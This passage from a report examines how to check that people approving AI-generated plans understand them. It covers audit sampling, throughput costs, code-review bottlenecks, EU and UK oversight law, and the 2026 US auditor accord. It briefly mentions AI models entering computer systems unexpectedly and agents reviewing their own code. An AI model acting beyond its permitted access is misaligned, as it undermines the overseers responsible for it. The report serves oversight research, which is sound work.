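The number of audits depends on how common failures are and how sure the auditors want to be of finding one. Let *f* be the share of approvals that would fail an audit. One audit of a randomly chosen approval finds no failure with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent audits all find none with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the auditors want a probability *D* of finding at least one failure, they need:

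1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ = *D*

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 10 per cent of approvals would fail and the auditors want a 90 per cent chance of finding one, *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or 21.9, so they need 22 audits. The table gives the results Bodkin and colleagues report for failure rates of 5, 10 and 25 per cent, and a result for 1 per cent calculated with the same formula.

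| Approvals that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of approvals, as long as the auditors sample only a small fraction of them. A company with 100,000 approvals a year needs about as many audits as a hospital with 250. This is the main advantage of sampling when AI systems produce more work than people can check.

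The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a failure. If auditors catch only 70 per cent of failures, they find a failure in 7 per cent of audits instead of 10, and need ln(0.1) / ln(0.93), or 32 audits. Nobody knows what percentage of failures comprehension audits actually catch.

Finding no failures in a small sample of audits does not show that failures are rare. If auditors catch every failure and find none in 22 audits, the failure rate could still be as high as 12.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate 22 audits would find no failures about one time in 20 (0.873²² ≈ 0.05). If auditors catch only 70 per cent of failures, the rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

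Auditors can also fail people who understand their work. If they do so in 5 per cent of cases, 22 audits of teams that all understand their work have a 68 per cent chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²²). After a single failure, the hospital should therefore hold more audits before it concludes that its reviewers have stopped understanding plans.

### Choosing which approvals to audit

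Random selection lets the hospital estimate how often its reviewers misunderstand plans, and gives every reviewer a reason to prepare. But it can miss small groups: a department that accounts for 5 per cent of approvals has about a one in three chance of being left out of all 22 audits (0.95²²). In *stratified* sampling, the auditors divide the approvals by department or type of plan and choose some at random from each group. Every group then gets at least one audit, though a single audit provides little evidence about the group as a whole.

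Auditors find more failures if they choose approvals with warning signs, such as a long plan approved in four minutes. Suppose such signs mark 50 of the hospital's 250 routine approvals, and that 15 of these 50 and 10 of the other 200 would fail an audit. Auditing seven marked approvals would then give a better than 90 per cent chance of finding a failure, as would auditing 22 approvals chosen at random from all 250. But the failure rate would be 30 per cent among the marked approvals and only 10 per cent overall, so the hospital could not use the first to estimate the second. Reviewers who learned the signs could also avoid them, for instance by leaving a plan open during lunch so that the review seemed longer.

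A mixture of targeted and random audits makes sense. With 22 audits, the hospital could choose seven by warning signs and 15 at random, spread across departments, and report the two sets of results separately. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mixture. They would not let auditors drop a randomly selected case after preparing for it, because auditors could then skip the teams that looked strongest on paper, and the sample would no longer be random.

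### Whether the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

The auditors examine so few approvals that much of the benefit would have to come from reviewers who prepare in case they are chosen. Bodkin and colleagues expect this, citing 1996 research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully.

Other work by the same researchers is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which relying on the automation could lead them into error. They varied how much the pilots had to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*,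 also describe their result in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. A hospital can announce audits, but it can't be sure that the announcement will make reviewers feel accountable.

Field experiments on corruption provide stronger evidence about audits. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction that auditors would certainly come and read out the results at a public meeting. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. In ordinary villages, 27.7 per cent of reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages expecting an audit (p = 0.058). One of Olken's alternative analyses put the reduction at only about five percentage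 points.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Results in villages audited both during and after construction did not differ significantly from those in villages audited only after the engineers had finished measuring. Officials also adapted to what the auditors looked at. The auditors did not check who had been hired, and officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. Reviewers who expect an audit might likewise study the subjects that auditors usually ask about and neglect the rest.

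In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied audits of a random sample rather than audits that were certain to happen, which is closer to the hospital's situation. Brazil's federal audit agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5 to 25 per cent. The share of public purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, but the quality of local health services did not change. Zamboni and Litschig suggest that officials had less to fear from audits of health services, because the penalties were lighter and the faults harder to prove. For example, if patients complained that a clinic had been closed, its staff could deny it.

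Misunderstanding a plan seems more like the problems in the health services than those in the purchases, because it is hard to prove and Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals. The pause on releases does give the whole team a reason to prepare. But even a motivated reviewer needs time and background knowledge to understand a database move, whereas an official can stop taking bribes simply by deciding to. If the hospital announces audits but still gives the head of pharmacy the same Friday afternoon to read each plan, it should expect little improvement.

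Audits may weaken other checks. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the Indonesian experiment, which had also invited villagers to meetings about how officials spent the money. They found that the invitations reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages that expected one. The villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. At the hospital, the engineer might similarly stop asking the head of pharmacy awkward questions if both assume an auditor will.

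### The one plan that matters most

Random audits are good at detecting a general decline in understanding, which is the danger Bodkin and colleagues mainly have in mind. If reviewers misunderstand a quarter of the plans they approve, 17 random audits will almost certainly reveal it. Random audits are much less likely to catch a single disastrous plan. If the hospital audits 22 of 250 approvals at random, any particular plan has a 91 per cent chance of going unaudited, however much harm it could do.

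The audit also comes too late for such a plan. An audit that follows the approval and takes days to prepare can still stop an AI company from releasing a model, but the hospital erases its old database on the same weekend. The auditors could always select plans with an irreversible step and hold the meeting before the work starts. Each dangerous plan would then get the thorough check the hospital needs anyway, and the sample would cover only the routine ones.

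### Independence, blame and depth

Auditors may have reasons not to find problems. Managers who want to release a product may pressure internal auditors, and outside auditors may depend on the company for fees or access. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the rules should prohibit conflicts of interest, that a board should oversee the auditors, and that the strongest version would be mandatory audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose.

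There is good evidence for that last idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Auditors can also measure emissions more objectively than they can measure a reviewer's understanding.

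Voluntary audits would lack most of these protections. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but the commitments don't cover tests of staff understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors rely on the cooperation of a few leading AI companies, which raises doubts about whether auditors would be willing to report failures. Bodkin and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing only for mandatory audits.

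Another worry is that a company will scapegoat its staff for a system they could neither understand nor control. Bodkin and colleagues answer that contributors are supposed to control what they build, that the team shares the responsibility, and that the company has to repair the failure without punishing anyone. This answer is reasonable for a team that chose how much to delegate to AI systems, but less so for the head of pharmacy, who is one person, did not write the plan and may not have set the deadline. An audit of a single reviewer should therefore also record how much time the reviewer had and whether the plan contained what they needed to know.

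Their answer to the risk of superficial audits is weaker. They point to qualified auditors, deep access and short notice, which make a thorough examination possible but don't show that one takes place. Testing the auditors as well as the staff would help. For example, the review board could ask a few people who had only read about a contribution to pose as the team that built it. If the auditors passed them, the company would know that its audits were too easy.

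No company has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of 22 audits at one AI company, which would not have to stop any work if a team failed. Two full-time auditors would spend the first two weeks learning about the company and then hold about two audits a week. The trial would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the staff's work on onboarding and access. Meetings would take up 132 of the staff hours, with four people spending ninety minutes at each audit.

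The trial would count as a success if, among other things, the auditors agreed on at least 90 per cent of their ratings before discussing them. Two auditors who each passed 95 per cent of subjects at random would meet this standard on average (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905), so the company should also report kappa.

Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found hardly any gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed their lack of understanding. Auditing a few people posing as the team would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to plant faults and have the auditors examine reviewers who had recently missed one and reviewers who had caught one, without knowing which were which.

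## What the checks cost in time and throughput

In an invented case, several hospitals pool their reviewers, who together have 400 hours a month for AI plans. A reviewer takes an average of 1.5 hours to read a plan and decide on it, so the group can approve about 267 plans a month if it refuses none. A half-hour check on every plan raises the time per plan to 2 hours and cuts the number to 200. If reviewers fail a fifth of the checks, and each failure adds 1.5 hours for rereading and a second check, the average rises to 2.3 hours and the number falls to about 174.

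In general:

plans approved = *H* / (*r* + *s* × (*c* + *f* × *k*))

Here *H* is the reviewers' hours, *r* the reading time per plan, *s* the share of plans checked, *c* the length of a check, *f* the share of checks that reviewers fail, and *k* the extra hours after a failure.

| Arrangement | Hours per plan | Plans a month |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.5 | 267 |
| Every plan checked, nobody fails | 2.0 | 200 |
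| Every plan checked, a fifth fail | 2.3 | 174 |
| One plan in ten checked, nobody fails | 1.55 | 258 |
| One plan in ten checked, a fifth fail | 1.58 | 253 |

These figures don't include the examiner's time. The examiner spends the same half hour asking the questions, and perhaps another half hour writing them and preparing the answer key. If examiners come from the same pool of staff as the reviewers, each plan takes 3 hours of staff time even when nobody fails, and the group can approve only 133 plans a month, half as many as without checks.

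Plans also have to wait, and the wait can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, plans arrive at random and the reviewers work as one team on one plan at a time. The average time from a plan's arrival to a decision is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If 190 plans arrive in a month of 20 working days, a team that can handle 267 takes about a quarter of a day on average to decide on a plan, and a team that can handle 200 takes two days. A team that can handle 174 falls another 16 plans behind every month. Real reviewers don't work quite like this, but any team close to its limit will have long queues, and reviewers with a long queue may read faster and understand less.

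Two hundred half-hour checks take 100 hours, about as long as two comprehension audits at the rate budgeted for the AI company pilot. The checks would find far more misunderstandings, though only those the prepared questions cover. But auditors work most of the hours in an audit. The pilot's budget includes about seven hours of the audited staff's time per audit, so two audits would reduce the group's approvals by only about nine. A hospital that is short of reviewers but can borrow auditors may therefore lose fewer approvals by using audits.

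### Why the loss grows as AI gets faster

When there are few plans to review, checks don't reduce the number that reviewers can approve. If the AI systems write 150 plans a month, the reviewers can check every one and still have time left over. At 300 plans a month, every hour of checking delays some plan.

Checks also take a larger share of the total time as the other work gets faster. Suppose staff once needed 100 hours to prepare and carry out a database move, plus 1.5 hours for the review. A half-hour check would have made the job 0.5 per cent longer. If an AI system cuts the 100 hours to two, the same check makes the job 14 per cent longer. And if good summaries cut the reading time to half an hour, the group could approve 800 plans a month without checks but only 400 with them, so the loss in throughput would grow from a quarter to a half.

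Economists describe this kind of limit with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output in software development and the human effort that follows, which means AI output is a poor substitute for that effort.

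A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what 0.25 implies:

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *B*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the AI system's work, *B* is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying *A* by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and increasing it further adds almost nothing. A comprehension check that uses some of the human effort reduces the input that limits output.

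### Code written and software released

Demirer and colleagues based their estimate on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when the tools were less common. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent and pull requests by 65 per cent, but releases of finished software by only 20 per cent. Older tools that complete code as the developer types raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.

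The human effort in this estimate includes testing, polishing and deciding what to release as well as review, so the study does not show how much of the lost gain is due to reviewers. Some of the extra code may also have had little value. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, even though more new apps appeared in most of those marketplaces. The data also exclude software that firms build for internal use, which is more like a hospital's database move.

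Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, come closer to measuring review separately. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. In the August version of their paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, without a statistically significant rise in finished tasks. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become the bottleneck.

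Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November, with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) gives the new version's main results in a newsletter article, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code rose by 44 per cent after firms adopted agents, and the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1 per cent. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review, spending an estimated 22.7 per cent less labour on coding and 43.4 per cent more on review. Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 per cent.

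Some of the findings fit the bottleneck account less well. Finished tasks rose by 13.7 per cent in the paper's November version, a borderline significant result, whereas the August version had ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent. More of the extra code now seems to reach users than the earlier data suggested. Jellyfish, discussing an early version of the paper, lists other reasons why faster coding might not produce more features. Teams may be waiting for design decisions, spending the saved time on testing, or using AI mainly for low-risk maintenance.

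Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and reviewers wrote 38.6 per cent more comments on each change. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large volumes of AI-written code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The slower reviews may be keeping the extra errors from reaching users. However, Woodruff also points out that firms which pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of serious failures.

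Reviewers elsewhere have become less thorough, though AI agents may not be the cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed the same way among 228 developers in repositories where nobody used agents.

In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 45 per cent of engineers named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI review.

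### What the hours buy

If reviewers' time is scarce, a hospital might get more safety by spending it on something else. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI systems should replace mandatory human review of routine code changes. A human reviewer looks mostly at the changed lines, while an AI system can take in the whole program, its tests and its history, then fix a problem and test the fix. Monperrus argues that people asked to review AI-written code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so the hospital spends reviewers' time on assurance it doesn't get. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

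Monperrus reports no experiments of his own, but cites work in which AI systems wrote review comments that were about as good as those of trained reviewers. He accepts that an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistake that an AI author makes, and recommends using several independent systems that must agree and can report uncertainty. Many firms use a weaker check. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

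Firm-level data give his proposal only modest support so far. According to Woodruff, 79.1 per cent of the firms in the November paper had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing and approval still slowed down. Jellyfish compared 18 of its own developers who used an AI reviewer with 54 who didn't. The users completed about twice as many pull requests, 38.2 each against 18.4, but their requests averaged 268 lines, against 1,481 for the others. That is about 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user, so the users were not getting twice as much code through review. Jellyfish also acknowledges that the users weren't a random group.

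For some dangers, an automated test is clearly a better use of time than testing the reviewer. The hospital plan calls for comparing the records of 500 of 60,000 patients before erasing the old database. A computer could compare all of them, so the head of pharmacy would no longer have to judge whether 500 are enough. A staged trial would also help. If the AI system moved one ward first, the allergy gap would put only that ward's patients at risk, and staff might discover it before the other wards moved.

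The objection to Monperrus is that none of these measures keeps anyone able to intervene. When a move halts at step 25, an engineer who knows only that every test passed won't know to tell the wards to check new allergies by hand. On shared knowledge, Monperrus answers that AI systems can write explanations on demand. But explanations often make people more confident without improving their predictions, so the hospital would still have to test whether anyone had understood them.

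Evidence for the reply comes mostly from studies and reports about people who write code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who had used an AI assistant did worst on debugging questions. Beginners who had to explain AI-written code were much better at repairing it later. Scientific American reports that engineers are already helping co-workers whose AI-built software is incomplete. These findings suggest that understanding matters when something breaks, but they don't show that checking an approver's understanding is the most efficient way to preserve it. No published experiment seems to have compared comprehension checks with the same hours spent on tests or AI review.

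Until somebody runs that experiment, a hospital can at least work out what a check would have to achieve to justify the delays. In the invented case, checking every plan reduces approvals from 267 to 174 a month, a drop of 93, and exposes about 35 misunderstandings. Suppose one in 20 of these would have led to an approval that harmed a patient. The checks then prevent about 1.7 harmful approvals a month and delay roughly 53 plans for each one prevented. Most people would accept that delay to protect patients. If only one misunderstanding in 500 would have done harm, the checks delay about 1,300 plans for each harmful approval prevented, and some of those plans may have been meant to make patients safer.

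The one-in-20 figure is a guess, and it will vary greatly between kinds of plan. For transfers of stock lists it is probably close to zero, and the hospital should spend the hours on automated tests instead. For plans that erase records or change what doctors see, harm is much more likely, and so is the need for somebody to step in. The hospital should use both the tests and the check for these plans, because a test covers only the failures somebody expected.

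### Making the checks cheaper

The group would need about 213 more hours a month to check every plan and still approve 267. It could hire more reviewers, but they would have to know the hospitals' systems. Woodruff makes the same point about software, where most reviews go to people who already know the code.

The easiest way to save review time is to check fewer plans. Suppose a tenth of the plans contain an irreversible step or could injure patients, and the hospitals check all of these and a random tenth of the rest, 19 per cent in total. If reviewers fail a fifth of the checks, they can approve 242 plans a month instead of 174. This approach depends on sorting the plans correctly, since a dangerous plan labelled routine has only a one in ten chance of being checked.

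Smaller plans are easier to read, and Woodruff recommends limiting the size of each change. But splitting every plan in two can increase the total review time. If each half takes 45 minutes to read and needs its own half-hour check, the original plan takes 2.5 hours instead of 2, and the group can review only 160 a month instead of 200, even if nobody fails. Splitting can also hide a danger. If step 18 of the hospital plan were in one document and step 31 in another, a reviewer could understand both documents and still miss the allergy gap. Dividing the plan just before the erasure would avoid this, because both steps would stay in the first part.

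Better explanations could reduce both failures and reading time. Halving the failures would raise approvals from 174 to 186. Cutting the reading time from 1.5 hours to one would raise them to 222, so a hospital will be tempted to aim for shorter reading, but it should then watch the failure rate, because reviewers can also save half an hour by skipping the difficult parts. Longer explanations give reviewers more to read and don't necessarily help them. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer after developers started working with agents. The hospitals could try two styles of explanation on similar plans and keep the one whose readers pass more checks per hour of reading.

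AI examiners save human examiners' time but not reviewers' time. When examiners came from the same pool as reviewers, each plan took 3 hours. If an AI system wrote and asked the questions, and two people then spent ten minutes each scoring the critical answers, each plan would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The group could then approve 171 plans a month instead of 133. Somebody would still have to settle the answer key for dangerous plans, which would use up some of the time saved.

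AI can also take over some of the paperwork around an approval. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's advice to move staff to the late stages where work piles up and to use AI to reduce the red tape of approvals. Demirer thinks this works if the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. An AI system could therefore collect signatures and book the engineers, but the approval itself depends on institutional knowledge, such as which database the allergy program reads.

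These savings may lead managers to measure only speed. Woodruff warns that the time to approval falls both when reviewers understand changes faster and when they stop trying, and that the two look the same on a dashboard. The hospitals can tell them apart by keeping the random checks, which reduce throughput by about 14 approvals a month out of 267. If approvals speed up and the failure rate stays at 20 per cent, the reviewers have probably become more efficient, but if the failure rate climbs to 40 per cent, they have probably stopped reading carefully.

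## What a regulator can require and inspect

A hospital whose reviewers are short of time may drop its comprehension checks, however useful they are. A regulator could prevent this only if the law gives it a requirement to enforce. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in some AI decisions. The European Union's AI Act is more specific.

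### What the law asks of human overseers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. They fall on *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, who use it. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

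Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to understand the AI system, so a provider could comply by supplying an excellent manual even if nobody at the hospital opened it. Article 26 is stricter because it requires the overseer to be competent, but it names no test of competence. Both articles are mainly about understanding the system, not a particular plan. The head of pharmacy could know that the system sometimes overlooks connected programs and still not know that step 38 erases the old database. The duty about interpreting output comes closest to requiring that overseers understand a plan, since a plan is an output.

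These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards that companies need in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system that plans database moves probably falls outside both lists, so these articles might never apply to the hospital plan.

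The same regulation weakened a wider duty to make staff literate in AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve", so European data-protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK wrote "meaningful human involvement" into its own law in 2025.

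The UK regulator's guidance on AI comes closest to requiring proof. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated. The guidance does not prescribe a test of understanding. These rules protect people who are the subject of a decision, such as loan applicants, and would not usually cover a database migration.

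| Rule | What it requires | Must anyone demonstrate understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers are able to understand the system and interpret its output | No, only the opportunity |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | They must be competent, but no test is named |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Companies support AI literacy | No |
| Data-protection guidance | A person with authority and competence really considers the decision | The assessment must be real, but no test is named |

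Technical standards could fill in the missing detail. A draft European standard on human oversight, published by the German standards institute DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for testing for automation bias, training material and overload. It has none for testing whether overseers understand the system or its outputs, and its only heading on reviewers' competence is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. DIN invited comments until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists "Awareness. Forced error" among the oversight measures in a non-binding guide. This appears, from its name, to mean making deliberate mistakes to keep people alert, much like planting faults.

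A provider can require comprehension checks without waiting for a standard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets providers specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a high-risk planning system required a comprehension check before any irreversible step, a hospital that skipped the check would be violating the instructions, and so probably the law.

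### Comprehension tests that regulators already set

Regulators in other fields have required comprehension tests for years. Before a company can sell a medicine in the EU, it has to consult patients about the leaflet in the box. In one method, described in the Commission's 2009 guideline, interviewers test the leaflet on two rounds of ten people who might use the medicine, after a small pilot. They ask 12 to 15 questions about the points that matter most for safe use, and participants find each answer in the leaflet and explain it in their own words.

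The leaflet passes if 90 per cent of participants can find each answer and 90 per cent of those understand it. In practice, at least 16 of the 20 must find and understand each answer. If the leaflet fails, the company rewrites it and tests it again. The authority must refuse to license a medicine whose leaflet does not comply with the law.

Twenty people are enough to expose a badly confusing sentence but too few to measure comprehension. If only 70 per cent of patients could answer a question, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that at least 16 of the 20 tested would get it right. A result of exactly 16 is compatible with a true figure from 56 to 94 per cent.

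The US approach to nonprescription drug labels is more statistical. The Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance sets no single sample size or pass mark. Manufacturers rank their messages by clinical consequence, choose a target for each of the main ones, and recruit a sample that is large enough to test those targets and includes people with limited literacy. Many questions describe an imaginary person and ask what that person should do, so participants have to apply the label instead of repeating it. A strict manufacturer might require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above a target of 90 per cent, which would mean that about 93 per cent of 400 participants had to answer correctly.

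A label that misses its target is usually rewritten, but sometimes the problem is the decision consumers have to make rather than the wording. In 2008 the FDA refused to let Merck sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription. In Merck's research, many consumers who thought the drug was right for them did not meet the conditions on the label.

Leaflet and label tests examine a document, and a patient who misunderstands the leaflet can still buy the medicine. These tests are a good model for enforcing a duty already in the AI Act, because a test can settle whether a system "enables" people to understand it. A regulator could have the developer of a planning system give a typical plan to 20 pharmacists and ask them what happens if the plan stops halfway. If only nine answered correctly, the developer would have to change how its system writes plans. The hospital would still have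 to test its own reviewer, who may not understand a plan that most pharmacists do.

Since October 2023, a UK firm that markets crypto assets to ordinary consumers has had to assess whether the investment is appropriate for each new customer. It cannot take the order unless it concludes that the customer has the knowledge or experience to understand the risks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists the subjects to cover, such as the chance of losing all the money, but lets the firm set the pass mark. To make it harder for customers to pass without understanding, the FCA says firms should avoid yes-or-no questions and change the questions when a customer tries again. A customer who fails twice must wait at least 24 hours before trying again.

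The firm has a reason to pass people, because it earns nothing from a customer who fails. The FCA examined how firms ran these assessments and the other steps before a first purchase, and in August 2024 it published examples of the good and poor practice it found. A hospital that tests its own reviewers has the same conflict of interest when a plan would save it money.

### The American auditor commitments

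The six US companies that agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors did so voluntarily. Their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September. The accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outsider assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

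Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted deadlines under the accord. By the end of December 2026, each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, those controls must meet minimum standards that the company sets itself. Each company will also try to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

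Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, though Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and that the text leaves open the possibility of a later law.

None of the four layers covers whether staff understand what they approve. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the auditor's task is to "monitor model safety" and the controls cover problems such as models entering computer systems unexpectedly. An auditor could still examine staff understanding indirectly. If a company counts a person's approval as one of its controls, anyone assessing whether the controls work has to ask whether that person would notice a bad plan. A sentence in the minimum standards due in January could make this explicit.

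Without such a sentence, auditors will probably default to checking what existing schemes cover. Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors for that standard check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff who run them understand the work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the people who built the systems.

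### The file an inspector should be able to open

Employers often have little to show an inspector. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes organisations that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who was supposed to approve the hospital plan, but an inspector needs records made at the time of approval to find out whether that person understood it.

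| Record | What an inspector can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The comprehension targets and pass rule, with the time the hospital set them | Whether anyone lowered the standard after seeing the answers |
| The questions and the answer key, with the source of the key | Whether a reviewer could have answered by searching the plan, and whether the key was right |
| Every answer, including those from failed attempts | Whether the reviewer understood, and whether the examiner helped |
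| Each examiner's scores before they conferred | Whether the scoring was consistent |
| When the reviewer opened the plan, took the check and approved, and when work began | Whether there was time to read, and whether the check came first |
| Each failure and what followed | Whether a failure has ever delayed or changed a plan |
| The approved plan and the plan the system carried out | Whether they were the same |

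For the hospital plan, the file might show that the examiner fixed the seven targets on Wednesday and that the head of pharmacy opened the plan on Thursday morning. On Friday at four, the head of pharmacy missed the allergy gap. They reread steps 18 to 31, answered a new question correctly at half past five and signed ten minutes later. An inspector should find this record more reassuring than one marked only "passed", because it shows that the check can catch a mistake.

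The file has to be hard to alter, since KPMG's staff improved their audit files once they knew which ones inspectors would open. Software can lock each record when the plan starts. The file also has to be kept long enough for errors to surface. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs record what the AI system did rather than what the reviewer knew, and six months may be too short. When Veterans Affairs moved its records, staff noticed wrong drug identifiers about two and a half years after the error began. Three years would be a sensible minimum for plans that could injure patients.

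The hospital can keep the file out of appraisals by showing managers only whether a reviewer passed. Only examiners, auditors and the regulator would see the answers and scores.

### Records that should raise suspicion

A pass rate near 100 per cent can mean that the questions are too easy, that reviewers have seen them before, that examiners are lenient or that the reviewers are good. The number of checks helps an inspector judge whether a perfect record is suspicious. Suppose reviewers at each of 200 hospitals would pass 95 per cent of fair checks. If each hospital has held only 20 checks, about 72 hospitals will have a perfect record by chance (200 × 0.95²⁰). If each has held 200, the chance that any given hospital has a perfect record is less than 1 in 25,000. An inspector should therefore investigate a perfect record over 200 checks but ignore one over 20.

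Planted faults help an inspector interpret near-perfect scores on comprehension checks. If reviewers pass 98 per cent of the checks but stop only three of ten faulty plans, either the questions are too easy or the reviewers understand the plans and defer to the AI system anyway. The inspector can find out which by asking reviewers what the faulty steps they approved would have done. A reviewer who can explain this has probably deferred.

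Approval times are easier to interpret, because nobody can understand a plan they had no time to read. In 2019 Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. If the hospital plan is 6,000 words long, reading it once takes about 25 minutes. A reviewer who approved it four minutes after opening it would have had to read 1,500 words a minute. The reviewer may have read a printed copy or discussed the draft in a long meeting, so the inspector should ask before concluding anything. A long approval time is even weaker evidence, because the plan may have been open on an unattended screen.

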